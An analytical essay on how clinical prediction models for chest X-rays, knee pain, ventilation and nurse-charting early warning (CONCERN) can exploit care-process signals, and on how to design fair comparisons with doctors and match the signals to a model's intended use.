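In *Deep Learning to Assess Long-term Mortality From Chest Radiographs*, Lu, Ivanov and colleagues (2019) trained a network called CXR-Risk to predict death within 12 years from one chest film alone. The films came from a cancer screening trial that enrolled people aged 55 to 74 without symptoms at ten American sites. The researchers developed the network on 85,748 films from 41,856 participants, then tested it on 10,464 other participants and on 5,493 heavy smokers from a second screening trial, whom they followed for about six years.

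The AUROC was 0.75 in the first trial and 0.68 in the second. The researchers also sorted participants into five risk groups. In the first trial, 3.8% of the lowest-risk group died, compared with 53.0% of the highest-risk group. In the second, the figures were 2.7% and 33.9%.

They then checked how much of this they could have predicted without the network. They had ten risk factors, including age, sex, smoking, diabetes and past heart attacks, and nine findings that radiologists had recorded from the films, such as lung nodules and an enlarged heart.

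| Information | First trial: without → with CXR-Risk | Second trial: without → with CXR-Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' findings | 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.70 |
| Risk factors | 0.76 → 0.78 | 0.68 → 0.72 |
| Both | 0.76 → 0.78 | 0.70 → 0.73 |

The model's large lead over radiologists in the first row is hard to interpret because the radiologists were screening for disease and had not been asked to predict who would die within 12 years. Their findings also went to the participants and their doctors. If someone had a nodule removed and lived because of it, the finding became a worse predictor of death.

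The second row shows that a short questionnaire did about as well as the network. The network may have got much of its score by estimating age, sex and smoking from the film, which is of little use to a doctor who can ask the patient. But it did add some information beyond the risk factors and findings. After adjustment for these, people in the highest group had 4.8 times the hazard of death of those in the lowest in the first trial and 7.0 times in the second, compared with 18.3 and 15.2 times before adjustment.

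The adjustment for smoking was fairly crude because it used only "current", "former" and "never", and a film might show how heavily someone had smoked. Weiss, Raghu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning to estimate lung disease mortality from chest radiographs*, also adjusted a successor model for the amount smoked. Adding that model to the other information raised the C-index for death from lung disease from 0.81 to 0.83 in the first trial and from 0.72 to 0.76 in the second. Among 407 patients who already had lung cancer, it rose only from 0.75 to 0.76. The other information for those patients included the cancer's stage and treatment, which a treating doctor would know. These patients also differed from the screening participants in many ways, so the smaller gain may have other causes.

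### What films taken by protocol leave out

CXR-Risk is more convincing than most models that predict death from films because of how the trials collected their data. Staff X-rayed everyone in the chest-film arm on a fixed schedule, so whether and when a film was taken did not depend on a doctor's suspicion. They used the standard upright PA view for everyone, so there were no portable films to separate the sick from the well. People who come to a screening visit without symptoms are also very unlikely to have a breathing tube or a chest drain.

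Traces of earlier care remain. One published heat map highlights the middle of the chest of a man who died of cardiovascular disease seven years later. His film shows the wires that surgeons use to close the breastbone after heart surgery. The wires are evidence of both heart disease and its treatment. Adjusting for past heart attacks removes only part of that signal, because people also have heart surgery for other reasons.

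The films also show sex and body build. Other heat maps highlight the shadow of a breast, the waist and the soft tissue outside the ribs. These are facts about the patient, not the care, but a network that uses them isn't finding hidden disease in the lungs.

Site markers could also remain, because the first trial had ten sites. They probably wouldn't help much in the second trial, which took place at 21 sites, so the 0.68 there is better evidence than the 0.75.

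The date of the film is a less obvious problem. The first trial enrolled people from 1993 to 2001 and stopped counting deaths at the end of 2009, so the last people to join were followed for less than nine years. The network received no information about the length of follow-up during training, so it could have learned to give newer-looking films a lower risk. The effect is probably small, since three quarters of the test participants had at least 10.5 years of follow-up.

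Lu and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to people with symptoms or to other kinds of film. In a hospital, a network trained the same way would have access to all the signals the protocol removed.

### Asking radiologists to predict death

In *Radiologists can visually predict mortality risk*, Weiss, Taron and colleagues (2021) asked radiologists to predict mortality from chest films, as CXR-Risk had done. Four of the researchers had also worked on CXR-Risk. The team divided 300 films from the second screening trial into three sets of 100. In each set, half of the people had died within six years.

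Two radiologists judged the films together. On the first set, they recorded standard findings and minor abnormalities, and neither the presence of a standard finding nor the total number of findings predicted death. They also recorded, as yes or no, whether each film as a whole looked abnormal in a way that suggested a higher risk of death, and this judgment had an AUROC of 0.60. On the second set, they used a five-point scale and their AUROC was 0.69. They then reviewed the films again, knowing who had died.

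On the last 100 films, the radiologists had an AUROC of 0.68 and CXR-Risk had 0.67. The radiologists had practised on 200 films, while CXR-Risk had trained on more than 80,000.

In the earlier comparison among heavy smokers, the radiologists' findings scored 0.59 and the network scored 0.68. Much of that gap probably arose because the radiologists and the network were answering different questions. Two radiologists reached the network's level once somebody asked them about death, let them use a scale and showed them some outcomes, so the gap doesn't show that the network saw something radiologists can't see.

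The study is too small to rule out a moderate advantage for either the network or the radiologists, since the 95% intervals extend 0.10 on either side of each score. It also tested only one pair of readers, who reached each judgement together, so it doesn't show how well a typical radiologist would do alone.

Equal scores also do not mean that the radiologists and the network used the same features. Weiss and colleagues emphasise that the two put 82% of people in the same or neighbouring risk categories. With five categories and most people in the middle three, about 69% would match that closely by chance. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", the radiologists and the network agreed on 62 of the 100 films, and chance alone would produce about 55 agreements (both figures follow from the published counts).

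The radiologists and the network were also right about the same patients barely more often than chance would predict. Of the 50 people who died, the radiologists rated 39 as high risk and the network 38, and 30 were in both groups. If their errors had been unrelated, about 29.6 people would be expected in both groups. This suggests that combining the two could work better than either alone, though the evidence is weak because there were so few films. The overlap can't be calculated from AUROCs, which don't show which patients each got right.

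### Predicting knee pain

Pain is another outcome that doesn't depend on an expert's label, because the patient reports it. In 2021, researchers used pain reports to study why Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients, even when radiologists see similar damage on their X-rays. The cause could be something outside the knee, such as stress, or something inside the knee that the standard X-ray grade misses.

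The researchers trained a network to predict each knee's pain score from its X-ray, using 2,877 people from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research project that X-rayed its participants at scheduled visits. They tested it on 1,295 others. The average gap in pain scores between Black and other patients was 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then measured how much of this gap remained between patients with the same predicted pain, and between patients with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the radiologists' standard measure of arthritis.

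| Difference in pain by | Share explained by the standard grade | Share explained by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 9% | 43% |
| Income | 16% | 32% |
| Education | 8% | 30% |

The network explained 4.7 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the standard grade did, with a 95% interval from 3.2 to 11.8. It also predicted individual pain better, explaining 16% of the variation compared with 10% for the grade, but both left most of the variation unexplained.

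A network could get this result by recognising the clinic or the patient's race instead of the state of the knee, so the researchers checked for this. They trained the network on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, it explained 31% of the racial gap at the new site, compared with 7% for the grade. Each extra point of predicted pain was associated with 0.94 more points of reported pain before they adjusted for site, visit, age, sex, weight and past knee injury or surgery, among other things, and 0.77 more afterwards. A separate adjustment for race, income and education gave 0.83.

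The researchers also covered small areas of the X-rays one at a time and found that those in and around the knee joint affected the prediction most. Leaving out a whole site is a good way to check whether the model relies on a machine or marker found only there, but it works less well for one that several sites share. The researchers didn't report a separate adjustment for the scanner model.

Scheduled X-rays remove a doctor's suspicion from the data, but they can still carry signals unrelated to the joint. Dartmouth Health describes a study that used images from the same project to "predict" whether people avoided refried beans or beer, with AUROCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. A knee X-ray presumably doesn't show what someone eats, so the networks must have used something else, perhaps features associated with region, sex or background. This doesn't refute the pain result, which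 survived checks aimed at several of those signals, but it shows that a moderate AUROC alone is weak evidence that a model is reading the joint.

The pain study also compared measures of different things. The Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which dates from the 1950s, measures joint damage, whereas the network predicted pain. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers used their training data to work out the typical pain for each grade. They also reduced the network's score to five levels, like the grade, and it still explained 15% of the variation in pain. But they didn't ask radiologists to estimate pain from the X-rays, so the result supports only the claim that the standard grade misses painful features of the knee. The mortality study suggests that radiologists might well see those features if asked to look.

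### Adding chest films to intensive care records

Data collected outside screening programmes and research projects again contain care signals. Lu and Nemati (2026), in *Prospective Evaluation of Multimodal Respiratory Failure Prediction*, predicted which intensive care patients in San Diego would go on a ventilator within 24 hours. An existing model, Vent.io, which uses only the health record, had an AUROC of 0.752. Two versions of a new network that also used the latest chest X-ray had AUROCs of 0.860 and 0.858.

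The researchers also collected predictions from physicians. In 247 assessments, the physicians predicted ventilation 12 times and were right three times. They identified three of the 14 patients who went on a ventilator (21%), while the film networks identified 39% and 30% of such patients.

This is weaker evidence against the physicians than it looks. With only 14 ventilated patients, the confidence interval for the 21% runs from about 8% to 48%. The physicians also flagged only 5% of patients, while the published rates for the two networks imply that they flagged about 20% and 12%. When all the predictions are treated as yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is 0.59 for the physicians and 0.61 for each network.

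The two sides don't seem to have judged the same set of cases either. The networks' rates fit 23 ventilated patients among 189 cases, while the physicians had 14 among 247. Lu and Nemati describe the predictions as matched in time, so the difference may come from excluding patients without films or from how they counted cases. The two sensitivities therefore aren't directly comparable. With only 23 ventilated patients, the AUROC intervals would also be wide, roughly 0.76 to 0.96 for the better network and 0.63 to 0.87 for Vent.io. These intervals overlap, but comparing the two models on the same patients would be more precise than the overlap suggests.

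The films may not have produced the whole gain of 0.108. The researchers also retrained the part of the network that handles the health record, so the new network differed from Vent.io in more than its access to films. In an internal test where all the models trained on the same patients, the record alone scored 0.757 and the films alone 0.711. The two combined scored 0.776 with one network design and 0.833 with another, so adding films to the record gained 0.019 or 0.076.

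Any remaining gain could come from the lungs or from care. Breathing tubes should be rare in these films, because the network stopped making predictions once a patient was on a ventilator. But the start of ventilation was taken as the time when staff first recorded the machine's settings, so if they recorded them late, the network could receive a film taken to check the new tube before the recorded start. Other devices, such as central lines and feeding tubes, would be common. Film type could also vary, since some films came from other departments up to 72 hours earlier.

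The record-only model already used some care signals, including the time since each measurement and the drugs given, so the films improved on a baseline that mixed physiology and care. But that model had no list of the devices visible in each film, and a film could add this information regardless of what it showed about the lungs.

The developer could test this by giving the finished network each patient's own record with a film from another patient who has the same film type, devices and department. This would keep the care signals roughly the same but change the lungs. If the AUROC falls from 0.86 to about 0.75, the network was using something specific to the patient's own film, most likely the lungs. If it stays near 0.86, the gain came mostly from what the two films had in common. Patients with the same devices tend to have similarly sick lungs, so this test would somewhat understate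 how much the lungs contribute.

The developer could also train the second network design again with a short list of facts about the film in place of the film itself: whether it was portable or upright, which devices are visible, which department took it and how long ago. If this version scores 0.85, a network can achieve the gain without an image of the lungs, but if it scores 0.76, the list doesn't explain the gain. A third version, trained on films assigned to patients at random, would show how much of the gain comes from the network design and the retraining.

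A developer could also edit the lungs in the image directly. *RoentMod* presents software that adds signs of a disease to a chest film. When its developers added one disease to clear films, existing models often raised their scores for other diseases too, so a higher score for a disease doesn't always mean that the model recognised that disease. For the ventilator network, a developer could add fluid to the lungs, check that the tubes and lines haven't changed, and see whether the predicted risk rises. A rise would show that the network can respond to lungs, but not how much of the 0.108 they account for.

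### Designing a fair comparison

The developer should first decide which of the three kinds of expert the claim is about. To test whether a network reads films better than radiologists, the developer should give both only the film. If the model uses the health record, the experts need the same record, including the times of orders. Comparing the model with a separate group of treating clinicians can then show whether it improves on what the staff already know.

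The experts and the model should answer the same question. If the model predicts death, "What is the chance, from 0 to 100, that this patient dies within 30 days with the usual care?" is a better question for the experts than "Is this film abnormal?" They should be free to use anything they can see, including the tubes, because the model will use it too. They also need practice cases with known outcomes, because radiologists rarely find out what happened to a patient years later, while the model was trained on thousands of such outcomes.

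The model and the experts also have to make their predictions as of the same moment. If the model predicts when the film arrives, the experts shouldn't get blood results from that evening, and the model shouldn't get orders that the doctor placed after answering. If the developer wants to claim an early warning, that moment has to come before the recognition proxy. Treating clinicians should give their answers before they see the model's.

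The model and the experts should judge the same patients, including those who were difficult for either. If the experts can give only yes-or-no answers, the developer can set the model's threshold so that it flags as many patients as the experts do, then compare how many of the patients who died were flagged by each.

The third predictor in the comparison is a care-only model, which uses the film type, devices, department, timing and orders to make the same predictions for the same patients. If it also beats the experts, a model can beat them without reading disease better than they do.

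Finally, the developer should report the results within each care setting. In this invented example, the outcome is death within 30 days:

| | Ordinary wards | Intensive care | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Care-only model | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Full model | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The care-only model does worse than the doctors among intensive care patients and among ward patients, but better when the two groups are pooled. It ranks intensive care patients above ward patients, as a model can do by telling portable films from upright ones. The doctors may have judged each patient against others on the same unit, which would make them get many of those easy comparisons wrong. The full model's overall lead of 0.09 is therefore a poor guide to how well it detects disease.

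On the wards, however, the full model leads the doctors by 0.08, and the care-only model is well behind both. This is reasonable evidence that the full model uses information in the patients' measurements or films that the doctors missed. It has no lead in intensive care. The developer could therefore claim that the model ranks ward patients better than these doctors did with the same information, but not that it outperforms doctors in general.

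Such a claim needs many more cases than most of these studies had. With fifty deaths and fifty survivors, the interval around the radiologists' AUROC extended 0.10 on either side. To narrow that to 0.03, a study would need about 550 of each in every setting the claim is meant to cover. The number of experts also matters, because a result from two radiologists may not hold for others.

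## When care-process signals are worth using

Hospital managers sometimes want a model for tasks that don't require it to outperform their doctors, such as predicting how many beds they will need on Friday or identifying which patients the night nurses are worried about. For these tasks, evidence of what the staff did may be the most useful information in the record.

### The case for treating them as information

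*Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reports that nurses often recognise that a patient is getting worse through intuition rather than routine vital signs. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) gives some examples of what nurses notice. A patient turns paler as his oxygen needs slowly rise, or his blood pressure takes longer than usual to recover after a nurse turns him in bed. A developer who deletes charting times to clean the data may delete the only trace of such changes.

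Care-process signals predict outcomes, as Agniel and colleagues showed with the timing of blood tests. Whether that is a problem depends on what the hospital wants to do with the prediction.

Care-process signals are easiest to justify in forecasting. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the four largest contributions came from counts of earlier visits, including 19 admissions in the past year. These counts give very little information about his disease, but they are a good reason to arrange a follow-up call. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* page lists a similar project, which predicted how many patients would arrive at an emergency department each shift so that managers could plan staffing. A forecast like this only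 has to be accurate, and it will stay accurate as long as the habits behind it don't change.

Care-process signals are less straightforward to use in risk adjustment, which means comparing death rates after allowing for how ill the patients were. An order placed before treatment began can be a reasonable marker of severity within one hospital, but it can give the wrong answer when comparing hospitals. Suppose two hospitals have identical patients and a 5% death rate, but one orders a lactate test for 40% of patients and the other for 20%. If a model assigns a 10% risk to patients with an order and 2% to the rest, it predicts that 5.2% of patients will die at the first hospital and 3.6% at the second. The second hospital then appears to have 39% more deaths than predicted, only because its doctors order fewer tests.

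### How CONCERN uses nurses' charting

CONCERN recalculates each patient's risk every hour from the past 24 hours of records. The supplement to the 2025 *Nature Medicine* version of *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* gives examples of what raises the score. One is a nurse checking vital signs every two hours on a ward that requires them every six. Another is a nurse holding back a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate is around 60 when it is usually about 90. The score also depends on whether the nurse did these things at an unusual hour, and the system uses different models for different situations, such as a patient's fifth hour in intensive care on a Friday night.

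Doctors and nurses see the result as a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name on the screen where they log in. The icon doesn't interrupt them, and they can click on it to see which factors produced the score and how the score has changed over the past three days.

Rossetti and colleagues' 2021 paper found that a high CONCERN score was about as informative about an event 48 hours later as a high score on two vital-sign systems was about an event six hours later. The researchers often describe this as 42 hours' more warning than other systems. That lead is over the two vital-sign scores, not over the nurses, whose behaviour produced the CONCERN score.

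### The trial

Rossetti and colleagues tested the system in four hospitals in two health systems in the north-eastern United States. They randomised whole units instead of individual patients (cluster randomisation). Staff on 37 units could see the icon for their patients, and staff on the other 37 gave usual care without it. The hospitals' rules for responding to a deteriorating patient were the same in both groups. Each health system ran the trial for a year, one from October 2020 and the other from October 2021.

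The analysis covered 60,893 adult hospital stays of more than 24 hours. It excluded patients in palliative care and those with an order not to resuscitate or intubate.

| Outcome | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 | 265 | 0.644 (0.532–0.778) |
| Average length of stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 0.914 (0.902–0.926) |
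| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 (0.861–0.993) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 (1.093–1.426) |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.843 (0.658–1.080) |
| Readmission within 30 days | 2,544 | 2,234 | 0.986 (0.929–1.047) |

The hazard of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN and the hazard of sepsis 7.5% lower, but the hazard of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was 24.9% higher. The trial found no clear difference in cardiac arrests or readmissions. The researchers also report that stays were 11.2% shorter, but the ratio of 0.914 in their table corresponds to 8.6%, as do the average stays of 157.9 and 172.7 hours.

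NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% with usual care, or one fewer death per 250 patients. Those rates aren't adjusted for differences between the groups. Applying the adjusted ratio to the usual-care rate gives roughly one fewer death per 300 patients, which would still be a large benefit from adding an icon to a screen.

### Limits of the design

The most important limitation is how the researchers counted deaths. The 181 and 265 deaths include only patients for whom death was the first bad event. In each group, the deaths, arrests, sepsis cases, transfers and patients discharged alive add up exactly to the total number of stays, so each stay is counted only once. A patient who moved to intensive care and died there a week later would count as a transfer, not a death.

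This matters because CONCERN increased transfers. If it moved dying patients to intensive care sooner, the number of counted deaths would fall even if nobody lived longer. That probably doesn't explain the whole result. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. It had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers. Even if all 58 extra patients had died after transfer, more than half of the difference in deaths would remain. But this calculation is crude, and a count of all deaths in hospital would be much more convincing.

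Among 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer, patients from CONCERN units had a lower death rate than patients from usual-care units, according to a follow-up analysis that Columbia University summarises. This is somewhat reassuring, but a system that prompts earlier transfers will also send some patients who are less ill, which would lower the death rate among transferred patients even if the transfers didn't help.

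The groups weren't perfectly balanced either. Usual care had 12 intensive care units and CONCERN had 9. Usual-care patients also had slightly more chronic illness, averaging 3.51 on the Charlson index compared with 3.11, a standardised difference of 0.12, which is just above the usual limit of 0.1. The researchers adjusted for both, but with only 74 units randomised, other differences may not have evened out.

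Because patients also moved between units during their stay, the researchers switched from their planned analysis by unit to one by individual stay. They assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift, so someone could deteriorate on a usual-care ward and die on a CONCERN one.

Excluding patients with a do-not-resuscitate order could also introduce bias, because staff could write the order after the patient arrived on the unit. If a red icon prompted doctors to discuss the end of life with a patient who then declined resuscitation, that patient would drop out of the analysis before dying. The paper doesn't report whether such orders were more common in one group.

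### Passing on what the nurses know

The 2021 paper states that the nurse already knows the patient is at risk. Her notes and comments are in the record, but colleagues rarely look at them. The icon shows her concern to the doctors, who can order tests or arrange a transfer.

CONCERN can't give a warning before the nurse makes an extra check, so it would fail a test of early detection. Yet patients whose teams could see the score did better, so a model can help patients even if nurses already know everything in it. The benefit comes from passing the nurses' knowledge to others who can act on it.

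This is the most natural explanation of the result, but the trial didn't test it directly. The control group received usual care, so nobody knows whether a vital-sign score would have worked as well with the same icon, training sessions and posters. A hospital could also ask nurses how worried they are. Scores based on nurses' worry already exist, including one from the Netherlands, but they add to nurses' paperwork. A trial with one of these scores in a third group would show how much the charting model itself contributes.

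The signal can also reflect the concern of people other than nurses. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, points out that a relative may run out to fetch the nurse, or a care assistant may decide to take extra readings. She also asks of patients who get help very early, "was that rescue ever going to be needed?" This question matters in practice because of the extra transfers, and Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for JournalFeed, recommends that hospitals increase intensive care capacity before adopting the system.

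### Combining nurses' concern with vital signs

Information from charting can be used alongside physiology. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on 63,285 intensive care patients from 208 American hospitals. Of these patients, 5.4% died or had a cardiac arrest. The first model was MEWS, a standard score that adds up points for abnormal vital signs and reduced consciousness. The second used only how often nurses had recorded each kind of observation over 24 hours, and the third combined the two. Each model made one prediction per patient, 12 hours before the event or discharge.

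| Model | AUROC | Deteriorating patients flagged | Alerts that were right | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital-sign score | 0.67 | 24% | 12% | 0.16 |
| Charting frequency | 0.67 | 23% | 19% | 0.19 |
| Both | 0.71 | 28% | 26% | 0.25 |

The F-measure is the harmonic mean of the two columns before it, so it is high only when both are high. The vital-sign score gave about seven false alerts for each true one, while the combined model gave about three.

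The improvement over charting alone is good evidence that vital signs add predictive information to nurses' concern, because both models were regressions fitted to the same patients. The improvement over MEWS, the vital-sign score, is harder to interpret because MEWS has fixed points and a fixed threshold, whereas the combined model could give each vital sign a new weight. Some of the combined model's advantage may come from the new weights, and Wan and colleagues didn't fit a regression to the vital signs alone. They also counted a missing vital sign as normal, which would have made MEWS look worse.

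The timing of the predictions probably made all three models look better than they would on a ward, because the predictions for patients who survived were made 12 hours before discharge. Do and colleagues found the same problem in sepsis studies. The charting model was also simpler than the one in the CONCERN trial, because the database had no clock times to show whether a nurse had checked a patient at an unusual hour.

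### When staff respond to the score

A model that uses staff behaviour can change that behaviour once staff see its output. Suppose a score turns red when a patient has more than eight sets of vital signs taken in 24 hours, and the ward's rule is to check red patients every two hours. A patient who usually has four sets a day has six extra sets taken during a bad evening, and the score turns red. Staff following the rule then take 12 sets a day, so the score stays red even if the patient recovers.

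Staff could also learn to use the score deliberately. A nurse who can't get a doctor to come might chart a few extra readings to turn the icon red. Gleason suggests that encouraging nurses to show their worry this way might be good. But if nurses start doing it for less serious problems, a red icon will no longer indicate the same level of risk as it did in the training data.

According to the CONCERN trial's supplement, the researchers' original plan allowed for a new version of the model every three months in case charting habits changed in response to it. After an interim check at the first health system, they decided no update was needed and used one version throughout. This is mildly reassuring, but each system ran the trial for only a year, and habits could change more slowly than that.

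A hospital can look for this kind of feedback by hiding the score on a few wards and comparing them with the rest. If the score predicts deterioration less well where staff can see it, they may have changed their charting or successfully treated the flagged patients. Counting the observations per patient on both sets of wards would help distinguish these explanations.

Successful treatment creates a problem when the developer retrains the model. Suppose patients with a certain charting pattern used to have a 10% risk of death, and clinicians cut it to 4% by responding promptly to the model's alerts. A model retrained on the new data will rate the pattern as much less dangerous and may stop raising the alerts that helped lower the risk.

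### Old suspicions and missing tests

A score based on orders can also reflect an outdated suspicion, as Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues warn. Suppose doctors order troponin tests for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are having a heart attack, and the test is correct for 95% of those who are having one and 95% of those who aren't. A patient with a normal result then has a risk of about 0.6%, but a model that uses only the order will still predict 10%. A good overall AUROC won't reveal this error, but the developer can check for it by comparing predicted and actual risk among patients whose results came back normal.

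The opposite error affects patients whom nobody tested. Caruana and colleagues found an example in records of 14,199 people with pneumonia. Most had a value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, because the dataset used 0 for "not measured or assumed normal". The model rated these patients as lower risk. That was reasonable in the original data, where doctors probably skipped the test for people who looked well, but it would be dangerous in a crowded emergency department where a patient has no result because nobody has seen him yet. The awareness deadlock described by Prasad and colleagues is the same error in a setting where a doctor also makes decisions.

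Charting has a similar weakness. Gleason notes that nurses may enter vital signs later when a shift gets busy, and very sick patients are one reason shifts get busy. The patients who most need a warning could then appear to have had few checks. Clinicians who tried CONCERN before the trial pointed out the same problem, although the researchers think software can detect late entries. Developers should check whether the model misses more deteriorating patients on busy or short-staffed shifts.

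### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

Caruana and colleagues describe the best-known case of treatment hiding risk, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

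Another method in the project produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

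Suppose the risk of death is 11% for the average pneumonia patient, 6% for one with asthma treated in intensive care, and 20% for one with asthma treated at home. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts 6% for patients with asthma. If doctors use it to decide whom to send home, they will send these patients home, and 20% of them will die.

None of the usual accuracy tests would catch this. The 6% is correct for the test patients because they also went to intensive care. It would also be correct at any other hospital with the same policy, so external validation there wouldn't help. Removing the asthma rule would make the model's score on past patients slightly worse.

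The project's researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing the weight on asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a type of model that adds up a separate risk curve for each variable, plus a few for pairs of variables. The model's AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again appeared protective. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original researchers hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

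An expert can delete or redraw such a curve, but the data don't contain the right value, because hardly any patients with asthma went without intensive treatment. Deleting asthma may not be enough, since a related variable such as wheezing can carry part of the same pattern. The safest approach is to have clinicians look for conditions that the model rates as harmless but hospitals treat urgently.

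This error was especially dangerous in the planned use, because a low score would have led doctors to withhold care. CONCERN mostly prompts staff to do more, so a false alarm takes up time and perhaps an intensive care bed. Its green icon could still falsely reassure staff about a patient nobody has checked.

### Deciding by intended use

The table shows when care-process signals are acceptable and which test each use needs. It includes risk adjustment and decisions to give less care because these are easy to confuse with forecasting.

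| Intended use | Are care-process signals acceptable? | Test needed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting beds, staffing or readmissions | Yes, while habits stay the same | Accuracy on later months at the same hospital, repeated after any change in policy |
| Adjusting for risk | Within one hospital, if they were recorded before the treatment under study; rarely between hospitals | Repeat the comparison without orders and timing, and see whether the conclusion changes |
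| Sharing concern within a team | Yes, they are what the model is meant to pass on | A randomised trial that counts all deaths, then checks for changes in charting |
| Early warning before suspicion | Only if they come before the first sign of recognition | Score predictions made before that sign, using several recognition proxies |
| Deciding who can safely have less care | Not without evidence about what happens when care is withheld | Clinicians' review of conditions rated as low risk, then a trial with close monitoring |
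| Discovering signs of disease | No | A matched test set, edited images or records, and a hospital with different habits |
| Claiming superiority to experts | Only if the experts have the same information | The same question and patients for both, with a care-only model as a third predictor |

Evidence that a model works for one use doesn't show that it works for another. The CONCERN trial supports showing nurses' concern to the rest of the team, but it provides no evidence that the model detects deterioration before nurses do. A readmission model that works well for planning follow-up calls could do harm if a hospital used it to decide who doesn't need a call. If the model relies on past visits, it would give a low risk both to people who rarely visit the hospital because they're healthy and to people who rarely visit because they have trouble getting there.
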